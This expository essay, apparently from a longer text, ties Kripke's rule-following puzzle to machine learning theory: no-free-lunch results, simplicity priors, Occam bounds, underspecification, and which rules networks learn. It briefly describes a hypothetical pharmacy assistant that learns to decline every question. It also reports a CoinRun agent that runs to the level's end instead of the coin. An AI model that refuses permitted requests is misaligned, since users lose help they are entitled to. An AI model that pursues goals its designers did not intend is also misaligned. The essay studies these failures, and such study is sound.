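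In 2018, Gibbard replied by comparing meaning with goodness. If being good consists in being pleasurable, then goodness is a natural property with a straightforward explanation. The statement that goodness consists in pleasure is still an ethical one, though, and might only express approval of pleasure. Likewise, meaning addition could consist in some natural fact about a speaker, even though the claim that it does so expresses a plan. This answers the complaint that Gibbard leaves no natural fact for meaning to consist in. But a critic who asks what gives Glenn's plan its content will receive another claim about content, which on Gibbard's view expresses a further plan. Philosophers still dispute whether this is a vicious regress or just what a consistent expressivist should expect.

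George Wilson thinks it is a mistake to read the skeptical solution as denying that there are facts about meaning. He separates two conclusions that Kripke's readers often run together. The basic conclusion is that no fact about the speaker constitutes her meaning addition in the way the skeptic demanded. The radical conclusion is that nobody means anything. The radical conclusion follows from the basic one only if we assume what Wilson calls classical realism, the view that for a word to have meaning, speakers must first single out a property or function, without the help of language, and adopt it as the standard for all later uses. Kripke's Wittgenstein accepts the basic conclusion but rejects classical realism, so he avoids the radical conclusion. He can then say it is a fact that Jones means addition, as long as this is not taken to mean that Jones fixed a standard in advance.

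On Wilson's own account, what people mean by an expression "gets settled only over the course of time". This avoids the contradiction Boghossian found, because it doesn't require denying that there are facts about meaning. But if later uses help settle what a word means, Wilson has to explain how a later use can be a mistake. Michael Kremer argued that the view risks making correctness a matter of what speakers happen to think, and Miller argued that the skeptic can ask the same question about whatever settles the meaning.

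## What does learning theory say about choosing among rules that fit the data?

Philosophers who reply to Kripke's skeptic need something that makes addition the rule a speaker meant. Learning theorists, who study prediction from examples mathematically, need only know when a learner whose rule fits the examples can expect to be right about new cases. Kripke objected that simplicity helps us choose between hypotheses only when there is a fact for them to be about. In learning theory there usually is such a fact, the correct label of the next input.

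### Counting the rules that remain

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, give the example of predicting whether a bowl of oatmeal will be tasty based on whether it is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not. These three yes/no features make 2³ = 8 kinds of bowl. A rule classifies each kind as tasty or not, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules.

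We can write each kind of bowl as three digits that show whether it is hot, bright and smelly, in that order, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Suppose the eater has tried five kinds and found 100 and 101 tasty, but not 000, 001 or 010. Each result halves the number of rules that fit, from 256 at the start to 8 after all five. These eight rules agree about the five kinds already tried, and between them they give every possible combination of answers for the other three.

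| Untasted bowl | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Rule 3 | Rule 4 | Rule 5 | Rule 6 | Rule 7 | Rule 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 011 | no | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 110 | no | no | yes | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| 111 | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes |

Under Rule 4, hot bowls are tasty. Under Rule 1, hot, dull bowls are tasty, and this rule fits equally well because neither of the hot bowls so far was bright. Most of the other rules are harder to put into words. In every row, the bowl is tasty under four of the rules and not tasty under the other four.

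More data does not change this. With ten binary features there are 1,024 possible inputs, and the number of possible rules has 309 digits. Even after 1,000 of those inputs are labeled, 2²⁴ (16,777,216) rules still fit. For each of the remaining 24 inputs, half of these rules give one label and half give the other.

In *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* (1980), the computer scientist Tom Mitchell concluded that a learner needs an inductive bias. Suppose a learner keeps every rule consistent with its examples and predicts each new label by majority vote among them. If it starts with all 256 rules, every vote on an untasted bowl is a tie, so it can only repeat the labels it already has. If it instead considered only rules that depend on a single feature, the same five bowls would leave one candidate, rule 4, and it could label the other three. Its labels for 110 and 111 would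 be wrong if dullness also matters.

### No free lunch

Whatever a learner predicts for the three untasted bowls, its predictions are all right under one of the eight rules and all wrong under another. It makes one mistake under three of the rules and two under the other three. Averaged over the eight rules, it makes one and a half mistakes, the same as expected from tossing a coin.

In *The Lack of A Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, Wolpert (1996) proved a no-free-lunch theorem. For yes/no labels, it implies that every learning algorithm has an expected error rate of exactly one half on inputs outside its training set, however many examples it has received. The proof averages over all possible labelings with equal weight, as if a fair coin had been tossed for every input. It also counts all mistakes equally and assumes that the algorithm works from the data alone. The result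 holds regardless of how often each input turns up.

Under these conditions, even perverse methods do as well as sensible ones. Cross-validation, a standard technique, tests several learning methods on examples held back from their training and selects the one that did best. Wolpert's anti-cross-validation selects the one that did worst. On average over all labelings, the two have the same error.

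The result depends mostly on the equal weights. They amount to settling each label by a coin toss, so the labels a learner has seen carry no information about the rest. Sterkenburg and Grünwald therefore reject the conclusion that all learning algorithms are equivalent, since it rests on the assumption of a world in which learning is impossible. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, replies to this sort of criticism that he uses equal weights as a mathematical tool and does not recommend them as a description of the world. He adds that even if the real world is not uniform, it might depart from uniformity in a way that favors anti-cross-validation, so anyone who defends an algorithm has to say which departures suit it.

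This last point seems right, but in 1996 Wolpert also argued that equal weights are the typical case, because as many possible weightings favor one algorithm as favor its rival. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that this repeats the original assumption, now about the weightings themselves, where it has no better support.

A weaker result needs no weights. Whatever an algorithm predicts about the untasted bowls, the truth could be the opposite in each case. The algorithm would then get every bowl wrong, while another algorithm that always predicts those opposite labels would get every bowl right. So no algorithm that works from data alone can do well on every problem where some algorithm does, and each must have an inductive bias that suits some problems and not others.

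Sterkenburg and Grünwald don't think this justifies skepticism about machine learning. They point out that many standard algorithms take as input both the data and a set of candidate rules that the user considers suitable for the problem. Theory can then show that an algorithm will do nearly as well as the best rule in that set. An eater who suspects that only one feature matters therefore has good reason to choose the single-feature rule that fits the data best, although the theory doesn't establish whether her suspicion is right.

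### Bayes' rule with a prior

A list of candidates is an all-or-nothing bias. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, allows for degrees. The learner gives each rule h a probability P(h) before seeing any data, called its prior, and then calculates:

P(h | data) = P(data | h) × P(h) / P(data)

If the labels contain no errors, P(data | h) is 1 for a rule that fits all of them and 0 for any other. P(data) is the same for every rule. The calculation therefore removes the rules that don't fit and scales up the rest in proportion. For addition and quus, after any number of sums below 57, it gives:

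P(addition | data) / P(quus | data) = P(addition) / P(quus)

A learner who began by thinking addition a thousand times more probable than quus will think exactly the same after a million such sums.

Suppose the oatmeal eater gives rule 4, "hot bowls are tasty", a prior of 10% and divides the other 90% equally among the remaining 255 rules. After five bowls, the probability of rule 4 has risen to about 80%, and she is 89% confident that bowl 110 will be tasty. The data have eliminated 248 rules, but she prefers rule 4 to the seven others that remain because of her prior. Someone who gave the 10% to rule 5, which disagrees with rule 4 about all three untasted bowls, would be 89% confident that bowl 110 will not be tasty.

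### Priors that favor short descriptions

A learner cannot give infinitely many rules equal probability, because the probabilities could not add up to 1. It must favor some rules, and a popular proposal is to favor those with short descriptions. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces it in some fixed programming language. A string of a million zeros has low complexity, since a short program can print it. Most strings have no description much shorter than themselves, because there are so few short programs. At most one string in 512 can be shortened by ten bits or more.

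Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964 that a learner should apply Bayes' rule to a prior of this kind. In a simple version, a rule whose shortest program has K bits gets a weight of 2⁻ᴷ. These weights add up to at most 1 in a language where no complete program is the beginning of a longer one. If, for illustration, addition takes 100 bits and quus takes 120 because of its extra clause, addition starts out 2²⁰, or about a million, times more probable.

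For yes/no questions, this prior limits how many mistakes a learner can make if it always gives the answer with more total weight among the rules that still fit the data. Each time it makes a mistake and someone corrects it, the correction eliminates rules holding at least half of the remaining weight. The true rule is never eliminated, so a learner facing a 100-bit rule can make at most 100 mistakes, however many questions it answers. Nobody can build this learner exactly, because no program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every object, but researchers use it as an ideal for comparing practical methods.

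### Which language?

The length of a rule's description depends on the language. If a programming language had quus and its counterpart quus* built in, quus would take a single symbol, and defining addition would require a clause about 57. Similarly, defining "green" in terms of "grue" and "bleen" requires mentioning a date.

The usual answer is the invariance theorem. For any two general-purpose programming languages, there is a constant c such that any object's complexity in one differs from its complexity in the other by at most c bits. The proof uses an interpreter, a program written in the second language that runs programs written in the first. Any program in the first language will run in the second if the interpreter is included, so the shortest description in the second is longer by at most the length of the interpreter, whatever the object is.

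This makes the choice of language unimportant for some purposes. A learner that uses the quus language will make at most c more mistakes on yes/no questions than the 100 allowed to the other learner, and that difference matters little over a long enough run. The theorem also implies that only finitely many rules can have shorter descriptions than addition in any given language, because addition's own description is finite. Some variants of quus break down at a number other than 57. If that number has a thousand digits with no pattern in them, a program for the variant needs about 3,300 bits just to specify the number. Changing the language can make only a few of these programs short.

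But the theorem doesn't settle the order of any two particular rules. If addition takes 100 bits and quus 120 in one language, and the reverse in another, each rule's length differs by only 20 bits between the languages. The theorem allows this whenever c is at least 20, and an interpreter for a practical programming language usually takes thousands of bits. More data would normally outweigh such a small difference, but sums below 57 can't, because both rules fit them. To always rank addition above quus, we would have to show that one language is the right one. The mathematics doesn't identify such a language, though Lewis's theory of natural properties would if it is correct.

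### The Occam bound

Learning theorists can also prove guarantees that hold whether or not the prior is a good one. Blumer and colleagues (1987), in *Occam's Razor*, showed that a fast method for finding nearly the shortest hypothesis consistent with the data is also a fast method of learning. The bound behind results of this kind applies to any rule h that fits all m training examples. With probability at least 1 − d,

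error rate of h ≤ (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/d)) / m

Here ln is the natural logarithm and d is the probability that the guarantee fails. The learner must fix the prior before seeing the data, and the examples must be independent random draws from one source. The error rate is the probability that h is wrong about another draw from the same source.

This holds because a rule that is wrong with probability e fits m independent examples with probability (1 − e) to the power of m, which is at most exp(−em). When e equals the limit in the formula, exp(−em) is d × P(h), and when e is above the limit, it is smaller. The priors add up to at most 1, so the sum of these probabilities over all rules that exceed their limits is at most d. The probability that at least one such rule fits the data is therefore also at most d.

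Suppose there are 10,000 examples and d is 0.05. For a rule of 100 bits, ln(1/P(h)) is 100 × ln 2, or about 69.3, and ln(1/d) is about 3.0, so the error rate is at most 72.3/10,000, or about 0.72%. For a quus-like rule of 120 bits, the limit is about 0.86%. McAllester (2003), in *PAC-Bayesian Stochastic Model Selection*, gives a related bound that also covers rules with some errors on the training data. For rules with no training errors, this bound is looser, giving 6.0% and 6.6% in this example. McAllester stresses that the guarantee requires no relation between the prior and the source of the data. A learner with the quus language could therefore give an equally valid guarantee with the figures swapped, 0.72% for quus and 0.86% for addition.

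Both rules pass because the guarantee covers only inputs drawn from the same source as the training data. If that source never produces a number above 56, quus has a true error rate of zero on it, so the bound holds. Quus is always wrong on sums with a number of 57 or more, but the bound doesn't cover them. Even a source that does produce such sums may not expose quus. If they make up one sum in 100,000, there is a 90% chance that none will occur among the 10,000 examples. Quus then has an error rate of 0.001%, far below the bound's limit, even though it gets every one of the large sums wrong.

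The bound is also consistent with the no-free-lunch theorem. A learner that gives all 256 oatmeal rules the same prior gets a limit of 171% after five examples, which guarantees nothing. If a learner gives equal priors to every possible labeling of a larger set of inputs, the limit does not fall below 50% until there are more examples than inputs.

People often present the Occam bound as a proof that simpler theories are more likely to be true. Cosma Shalizi (2010), in *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs*, argues that simplicity plays no real part in it. Short rules get a good guarantee because there are few of them, so it would be a surprising coincidence if a bad one fitted all the data. Shalizi numbers all possible rules and considers only those whose number has the form m to the power of mᵐ, where m is a prime no larger than the number of examples. With 10,000 examples there are 1,229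 such rules. Nearly all of them have enormous numbers, and most would be long and complicated programs. Yet if one of them happened to fit all 10,000 examples, equal priors would limit its error rate to about 0.10%, a better guarantee than the 100-bit rule gets. (It is very unlikely that any of them would fit.)

In 2020, the philosopher Daniel Herrmann raised related doubts with what he called anti-Occam algorithms. *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms* (Keinath-Esmail and Louis, 2025) objected that his algorithms are ill-defined. Shalizi thinks this objection is unfair. In his view, Herrmann's algorithms are well defined but depend on how one writes the rules down, as do the original Occam algorithms.

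### Do real problems favor short rules?

Short rules may work because of what the world is like, even if no theorem favors them. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that real data and real neural networks both tend toward low complexity. Their version of the no-free-lunch theorem shows that when labels are random, no classifier of limited size can do much better than guessing on a large enough dataset, because random labels are almost always incompressible. They then show that real labels can often be compressed using a trained network that predicts them well, since a file needs to contain only the network and corrections to its predictions. For most of the datasets they tried, including images and tables, this took much less space than storing the labels alone.

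Goldblum and colleagues rearranged tables of data, on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on advertisements, into small images, and trained networks designed for photographs to classify them. The networks did well even though neighboring pixels were unrelated, and a bound of the Occam type accounted for most of their accuracy. The researchers also measured the probability that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, assigned to sequences of numbers. They defined a sequence's complexity as the length of the shortest formula for it, using only addition, multiplication, whole-number division, the number 2 and the position in the sequence. The probability fell exponentially as complexity rose. Even untrained GPT-2 networks with random weights assigned higher probability to repetitive sequences of two symbols than to irregular ones.

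This supplies something Wolpert had asked for, a description of how the world departs from uniformity and a reason to think that networks suit it. It is a weaker reply to a skeptic about induction, because the evidence comes from existing datasets and we need induction to expect the next one to resemble them.

The choice of language also matters for interpreting the results. GPT-3 preferred sequences that are simple in terms of ordinary arithmetic, which is the preference we want if it is to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. But the experiment included no rules with a sudden break like that of quus, so we can't infer from it how strongly the model would disfavor them. The simplest rule that fits also may not be the intended one. If all the pharmacy assistant's training conversations concern doses, "decline every question" fits them as well as "decline questions about doses" does, and it is simpler.

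Goldblum and colleagues study whether a learner can do well on a given problem, and they explicitly separate this from failures on out-of-distribution inputs. A preference for low complexity may explain why a network does well on new photographs or sums like those it was trained on, without showing which rule it would follow on other kinds of input.

### Equally accurate models that diverge

Engineers usually test a trained model on a random part of the data that they kept out of training. Two rules that differ only on kinds of input missing from the data will get the same score. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could produce many models that do equally well on such a test.

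D'Amour and colleagues begin with a standard epidemic model that has two unknowns, the rate b at which an infected person infects others and the number of days D that person stays infectious. Early on, when almost everyone can still catch the disease, infections grow at the rate b − 1/D, so the early figures determine only this difference. A disease with b = 0.3 and D = 10 and another with b = 0.7 and D = 2 both start by growing at a rate of 0.2 per day, and a forecaster who has only the first weeks' figures cannot tell them apart. But at the peak, about 30% of the population is infected in the first epidemic and less than 5% in the second. In their simulations, the forecast depended on the value of D at which the fitting procedure happened to start.

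They found the same pattern when they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a neural network that was then a standard image classifier, on the same photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the initial weights and other chance elements of training. On held-out test photographs, the average accuracy was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary photographs gave little indication of its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

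When identically trained networks disagree, this is important evidence that the training data left the choice of rule open and that something as arbitrary as the seed settled it. A network can also fail in deployment because the training data reward the wrong rule. D'Amour and colleagues cite a classifier of skin lesions that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious ones. Those marks did help predict the diagnosis in the training data, so any network that did as well as possible there would have used them. We would therefore expect identically trained networks to share the defect.

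Some of the differences would matter to users. Ten networks for detecting eye disease, which differed only in their random starting point for fine-tuning, varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. A hundred versions of BERT, an early language model, learned to judge how similar two sentences are, and their scores all had correlations with human ratings between 0.87 and 0.90. The researchers also compared how strongly each version associated an occupation with women with how many women work in it. These correlations ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, so some versions relied on gender much more than others.

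D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests, which check a model on inputs chosen to show whether it has a specific property its users need. These tests can reveal a difference that the held-out test misses, but somebody has to think of testing for it. If a pharmacy tests its assistant only on new questions about doses, it will not find out what the assistant does when a customer asks how to wire a plug.

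## Which rule do neural networks learn when the training data allow two?

To find out which of two rules a network tends to learn, researchers train it only on examples where the rules agree, then test it on inputs where they disagree. *Does syntax need to grow on trees?* (McCoy, Frank and Linzen, 2020) gives the hypothetical example of a learner who is told that a blue triangle is a "blick". A learner who then applies the word to a red triangle has generalized by shape, and one who applies it to a blue square has generalized by color.

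The networks in these experiments start with random weights, so nothing carries over from earlier training. The usual explanation for which rule they learn is simplicity bias, an inductive bias toward rules that are short or easy to represent. Researchers have measured this bias directly in very small networks.

### What random networks compute

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, studied a network with seven yes/no inputs and one yes/no output. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸ (about 3.4 × 10³⁸) possible functions. The network was large enough to compute almost any of them. The researchers set its weights at random, recorded which function it computed, and repeated this up to ten billion times.

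Among ten billion random networks, some functions came up over and over. If every function were equally likely, almost certainly no two of the networks would compute the same one. The counts closely followed a curve on which the most common function appears about once in 89 networks and the tenth most common about once in 890. Extended to all the functions, the curve's frequencies span about 39 powers of ten.

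To measure a function's complexity, Valle Pérez and colleagues wrote its outputs as a string of 128 zeros and ones, ordered by the numerical value of the inputs. They then used a method from file compression, named after Abraham Lempel and Jacob Ziv, that cuts a string into "words" and starts a new word where the string stops repeating what came before. The complexity is seven (the base-2 logarithm of 128) times the number of words, averaged over a forward and a backward reading, except that a string of a single repeated digit scores 7. For example, a function that returns the last digit of its input gives 010101 and so on. This string has three words, a 0, a 1 and everything else, so the function's complexity is 21. A string without a pattern has many more words and therefore a higher complexity.

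All the common functions had low complexity, K. The highest probability at each level of complexity fell exponentially as K increased, roughly as 2 to the power of −aK + b, where a and b are constants for a given network. This resembles Solomonoff's prior, which favors rules with short descriptions, but here the prior results from how a network's weights determine its function, so nobody had to choose it.

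It also bears on the problem of choosing a language, because we can count how often random networks compute each function without first choosing a measure of simplicity. Lempel-Ziv complexity depends on the order in which the inputs are listed. If the list were scrambled, "return the last input" would look irregular, but random networks would compute it just as often. Valle Pérez and colleagues tried several other measures, including the length of the shortest logical formula for a function and how often its answer changes when one input changes. All of them correlated with probability, though they ranked some functions differently.

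### From random networks to trained ones

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, tested whether a bias in random networks still matters once training begins. They trained a similar network on 64 of the 128 inputs until it got all 64 right. About 18 billion billion functions (2⁶⁴) fit those examples and differ on the other inputs.

Earlier researchers had found it hard to change a network's simplicity bias, so they could not rule out that some other property explained the network's success. Mingard and colleagues weakened the bias by drawing the initial weights from a wider range. Networks with the weaker bias made many more mistakes on the 64 unseen inputs when the correct function was simple, but both kinds of network did badly when it was very complex.

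The size of the bias matters because complex functions far outnumber simple ones. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2ᴷ. In the standard network, the probability of each one shrinks roughly as 2⁻ᴷ, so the two effects cancel and a random network is about equally likely to compute a function of any level of complexity. With the wider weights, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times more probable than the average function, but this was not enough to offset the number of complex ones.

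In the 2023 preprint *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard and colleagues also predicted the complexity of the functions that training would find. For each level of complexity, they multiplied the share of random networks at that level by the probability that the most accurate functions there would fit the training examples. The result closely matched the complexity of the functions that a thousand trained networks had learned. So in this small system, training roughly matched Bayesian inference with the random network as the prior.

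The preprint also covers networks that classify small images of digits and objects. Starting with a wider spread of weights again led to worse results. These networks are too large for the same calculation, so the argument that the same principles apply relies on the patterns being similar. Mingard and colleagues think much of the progress in models such as GPT-4 comes from inductive biases other than simplicity.

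### Two ways to form a question

It can be hard to say in advance which of two plausible rules is simpler. The best-studied example comes from English grammar. To turn "My walrus does move the dogs that do wait" into a question, an English speaker moves "does" to the front. She might be following a rule that moves the first auxiliary (helping verb) in the sentence, or one that moves the main verb's auxiliary. The two rules give different results for "My walrus who doesn't sing does move." Moving the main verb's auxiliary gives "Does my walrus who doesn't sing move?", but moving the first auxiliary gives "Doesn't my walrus who sing does move?"

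Children reliably learn the main-auxiliary rule. The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that they rarely hear sentences that would distinguish it from the other rule, and so must have an innate bias toward rules based on sentence structure. Other linguists dispute how rare such sentences are. A network is a useful comparison because researchers can control all of its input.

McCoy and colleagues generated sentences from an artificial fragment of English with a 75-word vocabulary. In half of the training tasks, the network had to copy a sentence, and in the other half it had to turn one into a question. None of the question tasks distinguished the two rules, although sentences like the one about the singing walrus appeared in the copying tasks. They trained 100 copies of each type of network from different random seeds, then had each network turn sentences that did distinguish the rules into questions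 and checked which auxiliary came first.

In a second test with the same design, the network changed verbs from past to present. For "my zebra by the yaks swam", the correct answer is "swims", to agree with "zebra". A network that makes each verb agree with the nearest noun would produce "swim". The table gives the median percentage of answers that followed the structural rule, for some of the networks in the study. The first four networks read a sentence word by word. They use three types of processing unit (SRN, GRU and LSTM), and some have attention, a mechanism for looking back at earlier words.

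| Network | Main auxiliary moved | Verb agrees with subject |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, attention by position | 5% | 0% |
| GRU, no attention | 1% | 4% |
| GRU, attention by position | 78% | 0% |
| SRN, attention by content | 64% | 0% |
| Tree-based GRU with correct sentence structure | 99% | 94% |

Two of the word-by-word networks favored structure on questions but not on verbs, so they had no general preference for it. Only the network that received a correct diagram of each sentence, and processed the words in the order given by the diagram, favored structure on both tasks. With incorrect diagrams, it chose the main auxiliary only 5% of the time. The ON-LSTM, a network designed to find sentence structure by itself, also chose it only 5% of the time.

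The word-by-word networks could have learned the other rule. When McCoy and colleagues added training questions that distinguished the two, a plain GRU and a tree-based one both learned whichever rule the examples supported, and they chose the right first word every time. The networks' results on ambiguous data therefore reflect a preference between the rules. The share of main auxiliaries also varied widely by chance, from 17% to 90% among copies of the SRN in the table, which differed only in the random seed.

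### How long to train, and on what

Later studies turned to transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. The first results suggested that transformers also moved the first auxiliary. Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, found that other researchers had ended training too early, following the standard practice of stopping once accuracy on new sentences of the familiar kind no longer improved. Murty and colleagues trained for much longer, and average accuracy on the distinguishing sentences rose from under 20% in the earlier work to about 80%. Networks of medium depth succeeded most often, while very shallow and very deep ones usually failed. The networks that succeeded switched rules during a long stretch of training in which their accuracy on the familiar kind of sentence did not change.

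Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) identified another cause in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*. Some researchers had trained networks to predict only the finished question, while others had trained them to predict every word, including those of the original statement. On five grammatical tasks, only the second method, which is used to pretrain language models, consistently led networks to learn structural rules. These networks chose the main auxiliary about 75% of the time on average.

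This looks odd if networks prefer simple rules, because moving the first auxiliary seems simpler than working out which one belongs to the main verb. Ahuja and colleagues suggest comparing the simplicity of whole grammars rather than of the question rule alone. A network that must predict whole sentences also has to learn how nouns and verbs agree and how clauses fit inside each other, and one grammar based on structure may describe all of this more briefly than a collection of rules about word order. They tested this on a simple agreement task, using Bayes' rule to compare grammars of both kinds by their size and their fit to the data. Transformers tended to follow structure when the structural grammar scored better, but not on a dataset where the word-order grammar did.

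Ahuja and colleagues also looked inside a partly trained network that moved the main auxiliary only 30% of the time. By switching off some of its components, without changing any weights, they obtained a smaller network that always chose the main auxiliary. Switching off a different selection gave a network that never chose it but still handled the familiar sentences perfectly. The original network contained both rules, and both could still be found at the end of training. When they added 10,000 examples that distinguished the two rules to the original 100,000, they could no longer find a part that followed the first-auxiliary rule. Asking which rule a network has learned from ambiguous data is therefore a little misleading, since its answers may come from a competition between two.

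### Copied sentences that change how questions come out

Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) found in *Sometimes I am a Tree* that the sentences for copying largely decided which rule a network learned, even though a network can copy "My walrus who doesn't sing does move" perfectly whichever auxiliary it would move in a question. They kept the ambiguous questions the same, combined them with several different sets of sentences to copy, and trained transformers from 50 random seeds on each set. When no copied sentence had a clause between the subject and its verb, all 50 networks failed to learn the main-auxiliary rule. When every copied sentence had one, the networks strongly favored that rule. All the networks got every familiar question right.

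Qin and colleagues explain that the number of words a clause puts between a subject and its verb varies, so a network that has to predict the verb benefits from tracking structure. The network then uses the same structure for questions. This transfer is not automatic: when McCoy and colleagues earlier trained a GRU on ambiguous questions together with verb examples that clearly required the structural rule, the share of main auxiliaries rose only from 1% to 9%.

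When Qin and colleagues mixed the two kinds of copied sentence, the results varied with the random seed. Some networks settled on the main-auxiliary rule and scored 100% on the distinguishing questions, others settled on the first-auxiliary rule and scored zero, and the rest swung between the two throughout training. With fewer than five sentence structures among the copied sentences, networks memorized those structures and learned neither as a general rule. With 50 or more, they reliably settled on one rule. In 2025, *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* extended this work to 80 seeds for each combination of network size and data mix. It again found that results fell into two clusters, so an average score of 50% may not describe any individual network.

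Researchers have also kept looking for a design that favors structure without diagrams. In *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks*, DuSell and Cotterell (2025) gave networks a stack, a form of memory that returns the most recently stored item first, which is the order needed for clauses inside clauses. One of these networks got 32% of the distinguishing questions right word for word, whereas earlier networks trained on the sentences alone had typically got none. DuSell and Cotterell point out that what counts as simple depends on the learner. A stack makes nested structure easy to represent, so adding one changes which rule is simple for the network.

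### A coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent that failed to learn a simple rule in a video game called CoinRun. The player starts at the left of each level and tries to reach a coin while avoiding monsters and other obstacles. Langosco and colleagues trained the agent by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to take actions that bring a reward. The agent received 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall.

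The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided obstacles and traveled competently to the end of the level, but it often missed the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with the coin in the middle, and the agent typically ignored it. The reward had been correct in every level, since the agent earned it for getting the coin and never for reaching the wall. But in training, "get the coin" and "go to the end" had always earned the same points.

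Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for something its designers did not intend. The term therefore depends on the designers' intentions as well as the agent's behavior. Langosco and colleagues also describe an agent that chooses a gem over a line, which they call misgeneralization if the agent was meant to collect lines rather than gems. The coin experiment shows that the agent is not simply seeking coins, but it does not show whether the agent is heading for the wall, for the end of the level, or just to the right.

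Varying the coin's position during training reduced the problem. Langosco and colleagues trained several agents, placing the coin randomly more often for some than for others. The more often the coin was placed randomly, the less often the agent ran past it. In the 2022 experiments, an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of each level could find them anywhere.

*CoinRun* (2023) describes an attempt to solve the problem without new rewards. Another agent trained on the usual levels and then kept learning on levels with the coin elsewhere, where it received no information about reward. The paper reports that the agent learned the correct goal. Levels like these can reveal that the coin and the end of the level are separate, but they contain no evidence about which of the two earned the points. The agent's preference for the coin must therefore have come from the design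 of its learning method.

### Digits, vehicles and elephant skin

The CoinRun agent did not need to recognize the coin, and networks that classify images take similar shortcuts. Shah and colleagues, in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), built datasets where a simple feature and a more complex one each predicted the label perfectly. In one of them, every image joined a handwritten digit, the simple feature, to a photograph, the complex one. The trained networks still classified every test image correctly when the photographs were shuffled among the images, but could only guess when the digits were shuffled instead. They had learned nothing useful from the photographs, even though the photographs alone would have been enough to predict the label.

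This held across several network types, training algorithms and initial weights. The result is good evidence of a strong bias toward simple features, but the datasets are artificial. Photographs rarely contain two features that each predict the label perfectly.

For ordinary photographs, the best-known claim is that image classifiers prefer texture to shape. Robert Geirhos and colleagues made images that combine the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. They reported that networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, mostly answered "elephant", while people mostly answered "cat". Researchers have used these images ever since to compute a network's shape bias:

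shape bias = answers that match the shape / (answers that match the shape + answers that match the texture)

The formula leaves out every image the network puts in some third category. Suppose a network matches the shape in 30 images out of 1,000, the texture in 20, and neither in the other 950. Its shape bias is 60%, though it can hardly recognize shapes.

Work from 2025 and 2026 has cast doubt on the test images as well. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that removing texture from the background, while leaving it on the object, raised the shape bias of ordinary networks about as much as retraining them on stylized images had on the standard test. The score therefore depends partly on how much texture the images contain. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) tests whether people can recognize what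 the images are supposed to show. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, people scored 0.73 for the shapes in the standard images and only 0.29 for the textures. On a new set of images, they scored 0.98 and 0.80. If people can't recognize a texture as elephant skin, it is unclear what a network's answer of "elephant" would show.

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) tests convolutional neural networks (CNNs), a type of image classifier, by suppressing features in a controlled way, and rejects the original claim outright. Other researchers still accept the standard measure and have looked for training that improves networks' results on it. According to *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025), networks come to rely on shape if their training images follow the course of human visual development. Citing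 texture bias as an established fact about image classifiers now seems unwise. This dispute does not affect the experiments with shuffled features, because they do not depend on the images used to measure texture bias.

### Simple rules and intended rules

There is good evidence that neural networks, at least small ones, tend to learn simple rules. If people usually have simple rules in mind, this might suggest that networks will tend to learn what people meant. But that follows only if the intended rule is the simplest, by the network's standard, of all the rules that fit the training data, and many intended rules are only fairly simple.

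Mingard and colleagues found a gap of this kind even in their tiny network. When the standard version was trained on half the inputs, the function it learned most often was typically simpler than the correct one. More examples would close that gap, because they came at random from all 128 inputs and would soon contradict a rule that was too simple. The number of examples made no such difference in CoinRun. The standard agent in the 2023 study trained on 100,000 levels, but the coin was on the right in all of them, so none could contradict the rule of going to the end.

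The result for the agent that trained with coins in the rightmost fifth is more encouraging. Its training levels also fit the rule "get the coin if it is in the last fifth of the level, and otherwise run to the end", which has an arbitrary boundary, like quus. The agent did not learn this rule, and went for coins in places where it had never seen one. One game is weak evidence, but we should expect this result from a simplicity bias. Such a bias works against rules that add an arbitrary exception to what people meant, but not against rules that leave out part of what people meant, such as the coin or the vehicle in the photograph, and it can make a network more likely to learn rules of this second kind.

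Explaining these results by simplicity can also be circular, because whichever rule a network learns, someone can find a sense in which it was the simpler one. If transformers had moved the first auxiliary, people would have said that counting from the left is simpler than analyzing a sentence. Since they move the main auxiliary, people say that one grammar for everything is simpler than many separate rules. Ahuja and colleagues reduce this risk by measuring the grammars separately from the networks, and their dataset where the word-order grammar scored better is a real test. But they did this for one small task, and nobody has a comparable measure for an instruction like "decline questions about doses".

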